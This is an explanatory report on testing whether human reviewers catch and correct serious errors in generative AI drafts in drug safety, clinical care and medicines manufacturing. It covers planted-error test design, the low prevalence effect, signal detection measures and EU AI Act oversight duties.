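# Testing the whole human-AI workflow: whether reviewers catch serious generative AI errors and whether systems stay within their approved use

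## What is tested when a person reviews AI output

Generative AI systems write drafts that a qualified person has to check, such as a note for a patient's record, a summary of a reported side effect, or an account of what went wrong on a production line. In human review, that person (the reviewer) reads the draft and accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. The workflow runs from the input, through the AI output and the review, to the record, message or decision that the organisation releases. Developers usually test the model, which is one part of the workflow. Testing the whole workflow means measuring what the organisation releases after review.

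### One report, from input to record

In an invented case, a pharmacist writes to a drug company that a woman fainted a week after starting one of its blood pressure tablets. She attaches a scanned hospital letter. On its third page, a doctor notes that the woman spent two nights in hospital because of the faint. The company's AI system drafts a summary saying that the patient fainted, stopped the tablets and recovered, but it omits the hospital stay. A drug safety officer reads the summary, sees that it matches the pharmacist's message and approves it, and the case enters the company's database as non-serious.

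Under EU law, a reaction that leads to a hospital admission is serious. The company must send a serious case to the European database within 15 days and a non-serious one within 90. The omission is therefore a serious error, meaning an AI error that could harm a patient, compromise product quality or break a legal duty if released. It is also a released error, because it passed review and took effect.

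The case could have gone wrong, or did, at six points:

1. Input. The company had approved the system for typed messages without attachments. Nothing in the software blocked the scan, so it went in with the rest.
2. Draft. The model left out the admission. Every statement in the summary was true, so a person reading only the summary had nothing false to catch.
3. Display. The officer's screen showed the summary beside the pharmacist's message, with the letter behind a link. An officer who never opens the link cannot find this error, however carefully she reads.
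4. Detection. An officer who does open the letter still has to reach the third page and notice the mismatch.
5. Correction. She then has to put the record right without adding a new mistake. If she writes the hospital stay into the text but leaves the seriousness field alone, the 90-day deadline stands.
6. Release. The database has to store her corrected version, and the company has to send that one.

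In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), the power to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognise that something needs doing and having the control to do it. An officer lacks the understanding if they cannot see the letter, and lacks the control if the database discards their edits.

Reviewers can also reject or rewrite outputs that were correct. The share of correct outputs they treat this way is the false alarm rate. False alarms waste time, and a needless rewrite can introduce a mistake.

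### From model errors to released errors

Suppose a company knows that its model makes a serious error in a fraction *e* of outputs. Reviewers notice a fraction *d* of those errors (the detection rate), and put right a fraction *c* of the ones they notice without adding a new error (the correction rate). The rate of released errors that began with the model is then

*e* × (1 − *d* × *c*)

plus whatever serious errors the reviewers themselves introduce. A test of the model alone gives *e*. It gives no information about the other terms.

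*d* probably varies with how often the model makes errors, so a better model may not always mean fewer released errors. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes consensus guidance on drug safety, warns in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) of the low prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are very rare. In a made-up example, one model makes 400 serious errors in 10,000 summaries, and its reviewers catch and correct 90% of them, which leaves 40. A more accurate model makes only 100, but its reviewers have grown used to clean drafts and catch half, which leaves 50. A company would have to measure whether real detection rates fall that steeply. If they do, a company that chooses the model by its accuracy will release more errors.

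Wrong output can also bias the reviewer's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it oneself, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so these percentages should not be used as estimates for hospitals. Still, they make it hard to justify relying on a reviewer's general competence instead of measuring how often the reviewer catches errors.

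### What "a human reviews it" establishes

The statement "a human reviews it" was true in Lyon, but it meant only that somebody had the job, saw a screen and pressed a button. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight needs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to automated decisions does not in itself improve outcomes.

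*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an organisation could try to show that its review works. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to over-trust AI and has a stop button. The Lyon company could meet every item on that list and the hospital stay would still be missing. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time while observers record whether they detect the bad outputs, step in when they should and override correctly.

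Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical testing requires people who know how to run user studies, that results may not transfer from one context to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems a reasonable way to save effort in low-stakes uses. Where a released error can injure someone, a checklist is not enough because it does not measure whether reviewers catch errors. The difficulty of testing should then affect how large and how frequent the tests are, not whether they are done.

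Checklists have also started to include measurements. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment, includes items on the error detection rate, the frequency of overrides and the regular injection of simulated anomalies, with a record of how accurately and how fast operators respond. These simulated anomalies are planted errors, which testers deliberately put into AI output to find out whether reviewers catch them.

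A high detection rate does not make up for a poor model. The same checklist treats a system as badly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and advises against putting it into production.

### Who reviews, and what a mistake costs

In clinical care, the reviewer is usually the clinician who is treating the patient or reading the scan. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on a head CT. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the marks and the images and decides what to do, often under time pressure. A senior radiologist audits these decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance. The radiologist signs the report, as a doctor signs a note or a prescription, and takes professional responsibility for it regardless of who or what drafted it. A mistake can mean a missed bleed, a late diagnosis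 or an unnecessary intervention, and it affects one identifiable patient, perhaps within the hour.

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of quality rules for making medicines. In GMP work, an AI system might draft a procedure or propose how serious a deviation is. A deviation is any departure from the approved process, such as a cold store that ran warm overnight. Quality staff review the draft and sign it. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a named professional with personal legal duties, must also certify each batch before the company may sell it. An error on one form can affect every patient who receives a tablet from that batch. Wrongly rejecting a sound batch wastes medicine that patients may be waiting for. The EU has drafted an AI annex to its GMP guide, Annex 22.

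Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines. Drug safety staff confirm what happened, how serious it was and whether the drug may have caused it, with physicians making the medical judgements. Once they approve a case, it goes to regulators. The patient in the report has already been harmed, so a mistake mostly harms later patients, who keep taking a drug whose danger nobody has spotted. CIOMS points out that failing to notice that two reports describe the same case does little or no damage, while discovering a serious reaction to a widely used drug too late is rare but can be a public health disaster.

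### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Regulators and companies describe human oversight with three terms from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, which CIOMS adopts. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision the system contributes to. Human-on-the-loop means people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor its operation, without seeing each decision. Human-in-command means people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

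*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives examples of three kinds of oversight in drug research. In its human-in-the-loop example, a researcher checks the AI's choice of participants for a clinical trial. In its human-on-the-loop example, a system processes non-serious adverse events by itself and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person. In its human-in-command example, a researcher approves, changes or rejects the AI's predictions of safety risks in a trial, which under the Commission's wording looks more like human-in-the-loop. CIOMS notes that the boundaries between these categories vary by source, so it is safer for a validation document to describe who sees what, and when, than to rely on the label.

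In the on-the-loop example, a person would have seen the Lyon case only if the system had flagged its own omission, because the case would have looked non-serious once the model had dropped the hospital stay. The EDPS cautions against relying on such flags because automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities and may not hand over control even when their uncertainty is high.

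Moving the officer into the loop would not have guaranteed a better result, because the definition requires only that a person can intervene. The detection rate measures how often the person does so when it matters.

### Two questions, and why they interact

Testing the workflow means checking whether reviewers catch and correct serious errors, and whether the system stays within its approved context of use. That context is the documented task, inputs, users, model version, role in the decision and review conditions for which the organisation accepted the system (the US Food and Drug Administration uses "context of use" for how a model will help to answer a particular question). Use that departs from any part of this context is out-of-context use, such as giving a scanned letter to a system approved for typed messages. A context control is a technical or procedural measure that blocks or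 flags such use.

Testing whether reviewers catch errors separately from whether the system stays within its approved use would be misleading, because a detection rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. The Lyon officer may have been excellent at comparing summaries with typed messages, because the whole story was on her screen. The scan fell outside the approved conditions, and her method did not work on it. An organisation could not have predicted this failure from a score on last year's test, which used typed messages.

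Reviewers may also perform worst when a system is used outside its approved purpose. The EDPS describes operators who defer to an output on specialised material because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts over-rely on AI especially in contexts slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Experiments also suggest that less experienced reviewers are more easily misled by AI errors. In the mammogram study, the least experienced readers rated 19.8% of images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, less than half the figure for the most experienced. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, found that incorrect AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

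This evidence is indirect, because both experiments compare people with more and less experience at the same task, while the concern here is a competent reviewer who meets an input or task that nobody planned for. Expertise also does not always help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found mixed results across ten studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. An unfamiliar document might even make a reviewer more careful. But an organisation that has measured error detection only within the approved context does not know how well reviewers detect errors outside it, and it would be rash to assume that they will notice both the use outside the approved context and the error. The EDPS concludes that operators' awareness of a system's limits is not enough, and that the system needs its own safeguards against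 operating beyond its intended function.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, both in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As far as deployers control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the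 intended purpose. Neither article sets a detection rate or prescribes a test, although an overseer who is aware of automation bias can still approve the Lyon summary.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley gives 27 July 2026 as the date that law enters into force. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers. Annex I includes medical devices. According to the International Bar Association, an AI system in this category is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The 2028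 date will therefore apply to much diagnostic software. For drug safety systems, CIOMS expects a case-by-case assessment, with legal advice where needed. A company that drafts GMP documents with AI would have to check its use against the same criteria.

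## Choosing the serious errors and building the test cases

A detection rate depends on which errors the testers chose. Reviewers who catch 95 of 100 planted errors may still overlook every omitted hospital stay if 90 of the errors were misspelled names. The organisation therefore has to decide which errors matter, and how much, before it builds test cases.

### Grading errors by what they would cause

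A simple severity scale has two levels. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, an evaluation at a 290-bed hospital in Japan, counted an error as major if it affected diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. The AI-written summaries contained 19 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the patient's record), ten of which were major. Five of the six outright fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors that the evaluators classed as contextual. An error's type gives some indication of its severity, but someone still has to grade each error.

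In pharmaceutical work, the grader has to consider all the consequences of an unnoticed error, including those that aren't clinical. If a summary gives the wrong date for a pharmacist's phone call, the error would probably be harmless in a clinic's notes but could be serious at a drug company, because the 15-day deadline runs from the day the company learns of the case.

Graders should finish rating how serious each error is before anyone sees the test results, because a team that knows its reviewers missed an error has a reason to call it minor. Graders should also ignore how hard an error is to find, since a subtle mistake in a dose does the same harm as an obvious one if reviewers miss it.

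A few errors belong on a separate list of errors that must never pass. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) borrows the term "never event" from hospital safety, where it means an incident that US and UK medical organisations regard as wholly preventable and unacceptable. Its example in drug safety is a drug name that appears in the AI's text but not in the source report, or the other way round. Such an error can attach one product's side effect to another, making the dangerous drug look safer than it is. A company might also list the omission of a death or hospital admission from a case, and a medicines factory might list a failed test result that the draft reports as a pass.

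No test can show that reviewers will catch every never event. If they catch all 30 planted examples of one, their true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/30)). Where software can check an item exactly, such as a drug name against a dictionary, it makes sense to block mismatches automatically in addition to human review.

### What a reviewer can find from the output alone

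Each test error also needs a type, because types differ in where the evidence against them lies.

A fabrication adds something that is not in the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated patient record attributed an increase in the patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to worsening control of the disease. According to the full record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The invented reason is a common one for raising the dose, so a reader of the summary would have had no cause to doubt it.

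A wrong-value error replaces the correct number, date, name or grade with another. For example, one AI summary in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as severe when it was moderate. A reversed-meaning error turns a finding into its opposite. Reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that the AI had reported a negative eye-movement examination as positive and an abnormal pelvic scan as normal.

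Omissions are the hardest errors to see because the output contains nothing to question. They may also be the most common. The physicians who used the AI chart summaries reported missing information more often than hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the notes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms. But the Japanese hospital found 19 hallucinations and one omission, so an organisation should not base its mix of test errors on the results from another system.

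A reviewer who reads the output alone can find an error only if it conflicts with the rest of the text or with general knowledge, such as a conclusion that contradicts the table above it or a dose of 500 grams. Fabrications, wrong values and reversed meanings sometimes create such conflicts, but omissions rarely do unless they leave a required field blank. Many serious errors can be found only by checking the source record, because every sentence of the output is plausible and consistent. The metformin explanation and the missing hospital stay of the woman who fainted were both errors of this kind. Testers should record whether each planted error can be detected from the output alone, because a reviewer who never opens the source can do well on a test full of internal contradictions.

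### The emergency room visit that became an admission

Staff of the FDA and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published an example of such an error in a 2024 poster, *Summarizing FAERS Narratives with Generative AI*. (FAERS is the agency's database of reported side effects.) They gave Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, a 160-word report and an example of a good summary. In the report, a 60-year-old man developed a rash and a closing throat half an hour after an injection of the diabetes drug tirzepatide. He went to an emergency room, received steroids and an antihistamine, and recovered. The model wrote instead that he "was admitted to the hospital". It also described the injection as his first dose, which was a guess, and left out that he had stopped the drug.

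Under the international definition, a reaction is serious if it kills the patient or threatens their life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is medically important in some other way. An emergency room visit alone does not make a reaction serious, so if a patient with a mild rash visits an emergency room and goes home with a cream, her case is non-serious. Changing "visited the emergency room" to "stayed in hospital" makes the case serious, so the 15-day deadline applies instead of the 90-day one. In the fainting case, the omission made a serious case appear non-serious.

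The tirzepatide case was already serious because the company had judged the reaction medically significant. The invented admission therefore changed the reason the case counted as serious, but not the deadline. In a database, it would still add one false admission to any count of hospital admissions after tirzepatide. Hakim and colleagues warn that an invented serious event can raise a false safety concern and draw staff away from real investigations.

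Automatic scoring did not expose the error. The summary scored 0.94 against a human reviewer's summary on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. The team also examined the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, hoping that guesses would stand out, but found no meaningful pattern. They concluded that people had to evaluate the summaries by hand. Gemma 2B is tiny by current standards, so the case illustrates a type of error but does not show how often today's models make it.

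### Collected errors and planted errors

Testers can collect errors from real use or write their own. Collected errors are realistic, because the organisation's own model made them. But someone had to notice them first, so a collection will have too few of the errors that reviewers tend to miss. A second team can find some of these missed errors by checking released outputs against the full source, but this is slow. The collection may also lack whole types of error. The Japanese hospital's 19 hallucinations included no reversed meanings, so a test built from them would not show whether reviewers notice one.

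The conditions under which errors are collected also matter. Fifteen of the errors in the emergency department summaries arose because parts of the original notes had been blacked out and the model filled the gaps, in one case with "headache". These errors would not have occurred with complete records.

When testers plant errors, they control the type, severity and number, and they know the right answer. But planted errors can look artificial, or be ones the model would never make. It seems best to use collected errors as patterns and reproduce them in new cases. For instance, testers can use the real substitution of "severe" for "moderate" as a template for altering grades in other reports.

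### How to plant an error

1. Start from an output that two people have checked against the full source. Text by a human author also needs this check: in the study with the metformin example, raters found 12 inaccuracies in clinicians' summaries and 11 in the AI's. If an unknown error remains, a reviewer who finds it will seem to have raised a false alarm.
2. Change one fact. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, who tests AI evaluators on chemistry results, recommends keeping everything else identical, because otherwise nobody can tell what the evaluator reacted to. This is harder than it sounds, and three of the five altered cases in her own pilot changed something else as well. The fact may also appear twice, for example in the narrative and in the seriousness field. Changing one creates a contradiction on the page, while changing both hides the error from anyone who does not open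 the source.
3. Leave the contradicting evidence in the source. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and verified that each was detectable. Without that step, a missed error may be the tester's fault.
4. Ask two experts who did not write the error to grade its severity and realism separately, and a senior colleague to settle disagreements. Hakim and colleagues used the same arrangement to judge AI translations of side effect reports.
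5. Balance types and positions, so that some errors sit in the first line and others on the last page of an attachment. Alharbi's reviewers, which were AI models, found 12.1% of the errors overall. One of them caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, yet neither caught a single reversed trend. A test with a different mix would have produced a very different average.
6. Make a sound copy of every altered case, and show each reviewer only one of the two. The sound copies supply the false alarm rate.
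7. Keep reviewers unaware of which cases contain errors, and how many. They can know that a test is under way, but file names, dates and formatting must not give the altered cases away. Instructions matter as well: when Alharbi added one sentence telling the AI reviewers to cross-check, detection rose to 22.2%.

### Why people miss rare errors

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low prevalence effect in 2005 with a task that resembled X-ray baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did.

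Part of the explanation is that people demand more evidence when they expect to find nothing. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell a target from a non-target) from the criterion (how much evidence they require before reporting one). If a share *p* of cases contain a target, an ideal observer reports one only when the evidence favours it by a ratio of at least

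((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With equal costs, that ratio is 1 when half the cases contain a target, 4 when a fifth do, and 99 when one in a hundred does. When targets are that rare, the observer would let through many doubtful cases that they would report if half the cases contained a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion, no reliable change in sensitivity, and no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

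People may also stop looking sooner when errors are rare, which could matter more for documents. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost later if an error is missed. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. If half of the drafts contain an error, the reviewer's best choice in this model is to check each draft for 20 minutes, which catches 98% of the errors. If a fifth of the drafts contain an error, the best choice is 16 minutes, which catches 96%. If only one in a hundred does, the best choice is less than a minute, which catches 15%.

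If a missed error did a hundred times as much harm, the same reviewer would catch 99% of errors even at an error rate of one in a hundred. In practice the patient or the company bears most of that harm, so a reviewer under time pressure may not weigh it fully. Lijo has tested the model only on AI reviewers. When he told one that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

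*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from professionals at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases contained cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

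The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. A change in criterion may also not fully explain the results. False alarms fell only from 27% to 20%. If only the criterion had changed, the standard model would predict about 17% of cancers missed. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in daily work, but 50 healthy mammograms are too few to be sure.

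An organisation that had tested these radiologists only in the laboratory would have reported a detection rate of 88%. In a queue of 10,000 drafts with 100 serious errors, it would have expected 12 of the errors to be released, assuming that reviewers correct everything they notice. At the detection rate in daily work, 30 would be released.

Whether reviewers catch an error may depend on how rare that type of error is, as well as on the overall error rate. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people playing a search game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who often see wrong dates could still fail to notice that a death was left out.

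All of these people were looking at images, which is a different task from comparing a text with its source. The laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when experimenters told people after each case whether they had been right, which rarely happens at work, and they saw signs of publication bias. In another team's experiment, observers who could correct their last response caught some of their own mistakes, and reviewers can likewise make corrections before signing. A test with many errors therefore probably overstates detection in document review, and test plans can allow for that, but it is unclear by how much.

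### Making the test more like the queue

One remedy is to make errors as rare in the test as they are in the queue, with long runs of correct cases between them, but the work increases quickly as errors become rarer. The table shows the work needed to test reviewers on 50 planted errors at five minutes per case.

| Share of cases with an error | Cases to review | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 8 |
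| 20% | 250 | 21 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 83 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 417 |

Evans and colleagues considered a laboratory test at about 1% prevalence and judged it prohibitive. Twenty reviewers could split the 5,000 cases and spend about 21 hours each, but each reviewer would see only two or three errors, too few to judge individual performance. Planting errors covertly in live work avoids the artificial queue, but it requires a reliable way to stop those errors from taking effect.

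A cheaper design plants the same errors at two rates, such as 20% and 5% of cases, and uses different reviewers for each. If detection is lower at 5%, the organisation should expect it to be lower still at 1%, because Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts when the difference in prevalence was larger. With 50 errors at each rate, only a large drop in detection would show clearly.

At either density, testers should withhold the results until the end and start reviewers on a run of mostly correct cases so that they settle into a normal pace. For this reason, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) began each condition in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* with 50 practice searches, at 10% prevalence and without feedback.

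Their experiments also suggest that planted errors can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. When they scattered 50 searches with known targets among 250 ordinary ones, participants found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Reviewers tested on many missing hospital stays may therefore learn to look for hospital stays, which is another reason to mix error types.

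Adding reviewers is a less dependable remedy. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and a majority vote of seven did slightly worse than a single student. Voting helps only when the typical reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong. Sending a case back whenever any reviewer objects should catch more errors, but it also combines every reviewer's false alarms.

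An organisation that can only run a test with a high proportion of altered cases should report that proportion alongside the detection rate, and should plan for a lower detection rate in the real queue.

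## Measuring whether reviewers catch and correct errors

A set of test cases with planted errors and error-free copies gives testers an answer key. They still have to decide what counts as a catch and how many catches are enough, and check whether an error that a reviewer noticed was removed from the record.

### Scoring the reviews

Suppose reviewers work through 100 drafts that each contain one planted error and 100 sound drafts. They notice 80 of the errors and put 68 of those right without adding a new mistake. They also wrongly reject or change 12 of the sound drafts. The three rates are then:

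- Detection rate: 80 / 100 = 80%
- Correction rate: 68 / 80 = 85%
- False alarm rate: 12 / 100 = 12%

Multiplying the detection rate by the correction rate gives 68%, so 32 of the 100 errors would be released. Reviewers would have missed 20 of them and noticed the other 12 but fixed them badly. The correction rate can't be interpreted without the detection rate, because a reviewer who notices only two of 100 errors and fixes both has a correction rate of 100%.

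Some reviews are hard to score because the reviewer rejects or removes an error without noticing it. She might reject a summary over a spelling mistake and miss the invented hospital admission. Or she might delete a paragraph because it is too long, not realizing that it contains a fabrication, and keep the paragraph next time. Testers can identify these cases by asking reviewers to explain their changes. It is probably better to ask after the session, with the edit history on the screen, because having to justify every change during the review could make people more careful than usual.

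Testers need to state whether they report false alarms per statement or per draft. A reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of correct statements will spoil about a third of error-free drafts if each draft contains 20 statements and the mistakes fall at random (1 − 0.98^20 = 33%). Testers also need to separate false alarms, such as removing a correct warning about side effects, from ordinary edits, such as making a greeting warmer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots of AI-drafted messages almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

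### Twenty physicians and four bad drafts

Biro and colleagues published one of the most direct tests of this kind in April 2025, in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care physicians to answer patients' messages with the help of AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a simulation in which physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 messages with a draft reply, and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

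- a mistyped medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed or failed to properly fix any given error in the AI-drafted patient messages. On average, a physician let through two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one physician dealt with all four of these drafts, and only five flagged the problem with the reply about the sick child.

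Depending on the error, 35 to 45% of the physicians sent the draft unchanged. Since 65 to 75% failed to deal with each error, between 20 and 40% must have edited the draft without fixing the error. Some of them may have polished the tone without noticing the problem, and others may have noticed it but fixed it inadequately. The headline figure, that 25 to 35% of physicians handled each error successfully, therefore measures detection and correction together. Because reviewers can edit a draft without fixing its errors, an organisation can't use the share of edited drafts as a sign that its reviewers are catching them.

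In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% empathetic, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate, and 80% said the drafts reduced mental workload. Of the 20 physicians, 15 called the drafts safe and 19 had sent at least one that contained an error, so at least 14 had done both. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system or feel able to check it is no substitute for testing whether they catch its errors.

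Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors, and four erroneous drafts in 18 is already a high share. The result is also hard to generalize because the patients were fictitious, so a careless reply could harm nobody, and all the physicians worked in one region. The main limitation is that the experiment included only four very different errors, from a typing mistake to an overlooked emergency.

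Review can also be much more effective. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to spot than a plausible reply that omits an emergency, and reviewers who often find errors have reason to keep looking.

### Separating skill from readiness to object

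A reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100% by rejecting every draft. To judge a reviewer's skill at finding errors, testers also have to consider the false alarm rate, which is how often the reviewer flags drafts that have no errors. Signal detection theory provides a way to combine the two rates.

The theory assumes that every draft arouses some degree of suspicion. Erroneous drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since a correct but unusual dose can look more suspicious than a smooth fabrication. In the standard model, suspicion follows a bell curve for sound drafts and another of the same width for erroneous ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects. Testers estimate both from the observed rates:

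d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer objects to sound and erroneous drafts equally often. The criterion is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when the reviewer objects readily.

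The table compares two invented reviewers who each check 1,000 drafts, 20 of which contain a serious error. In this example, both reviewers correct every error they notice.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Errors released | 6 | 2 |
| Sound drafts wrongly rejected or changed | 98 | 294 |

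A and B are equally good at telling errors from sound drafts (they have the same d′), but B objects more readily, so the detection rate alone makes B look far more skilled. B catches four more errors than A and raises 196 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra catch. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to recheck, each extra catch takes about eight hours. That is worthwhile if the error could kill someone, but too long if it would only delay a form. An organisation that wants A to behave like B could tell A to object more often. To reduce both misses and false alarms, it has to raise d′, for instance by making the source easier to consult.

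*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI, treating inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signals to detect. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment from another field, education. The researchers built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with them. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original. They had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed any scores.

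If clear disagreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so these experts were less sensitive and more reluctant to object than A and B. The experts caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

Because the experts answered on a five-point scale, the researchers could also measure how well the ratings separated good scores from bad at every cut-off. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that reviewers rate a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. The AUC was 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking reviewers how confident they are, instead of for a yes or no, therefore gives testers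 more information from the same number of cases. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts' own scores agreed only moderately, so these rates should not be used to predict how well reviewers would check a dose against a record.

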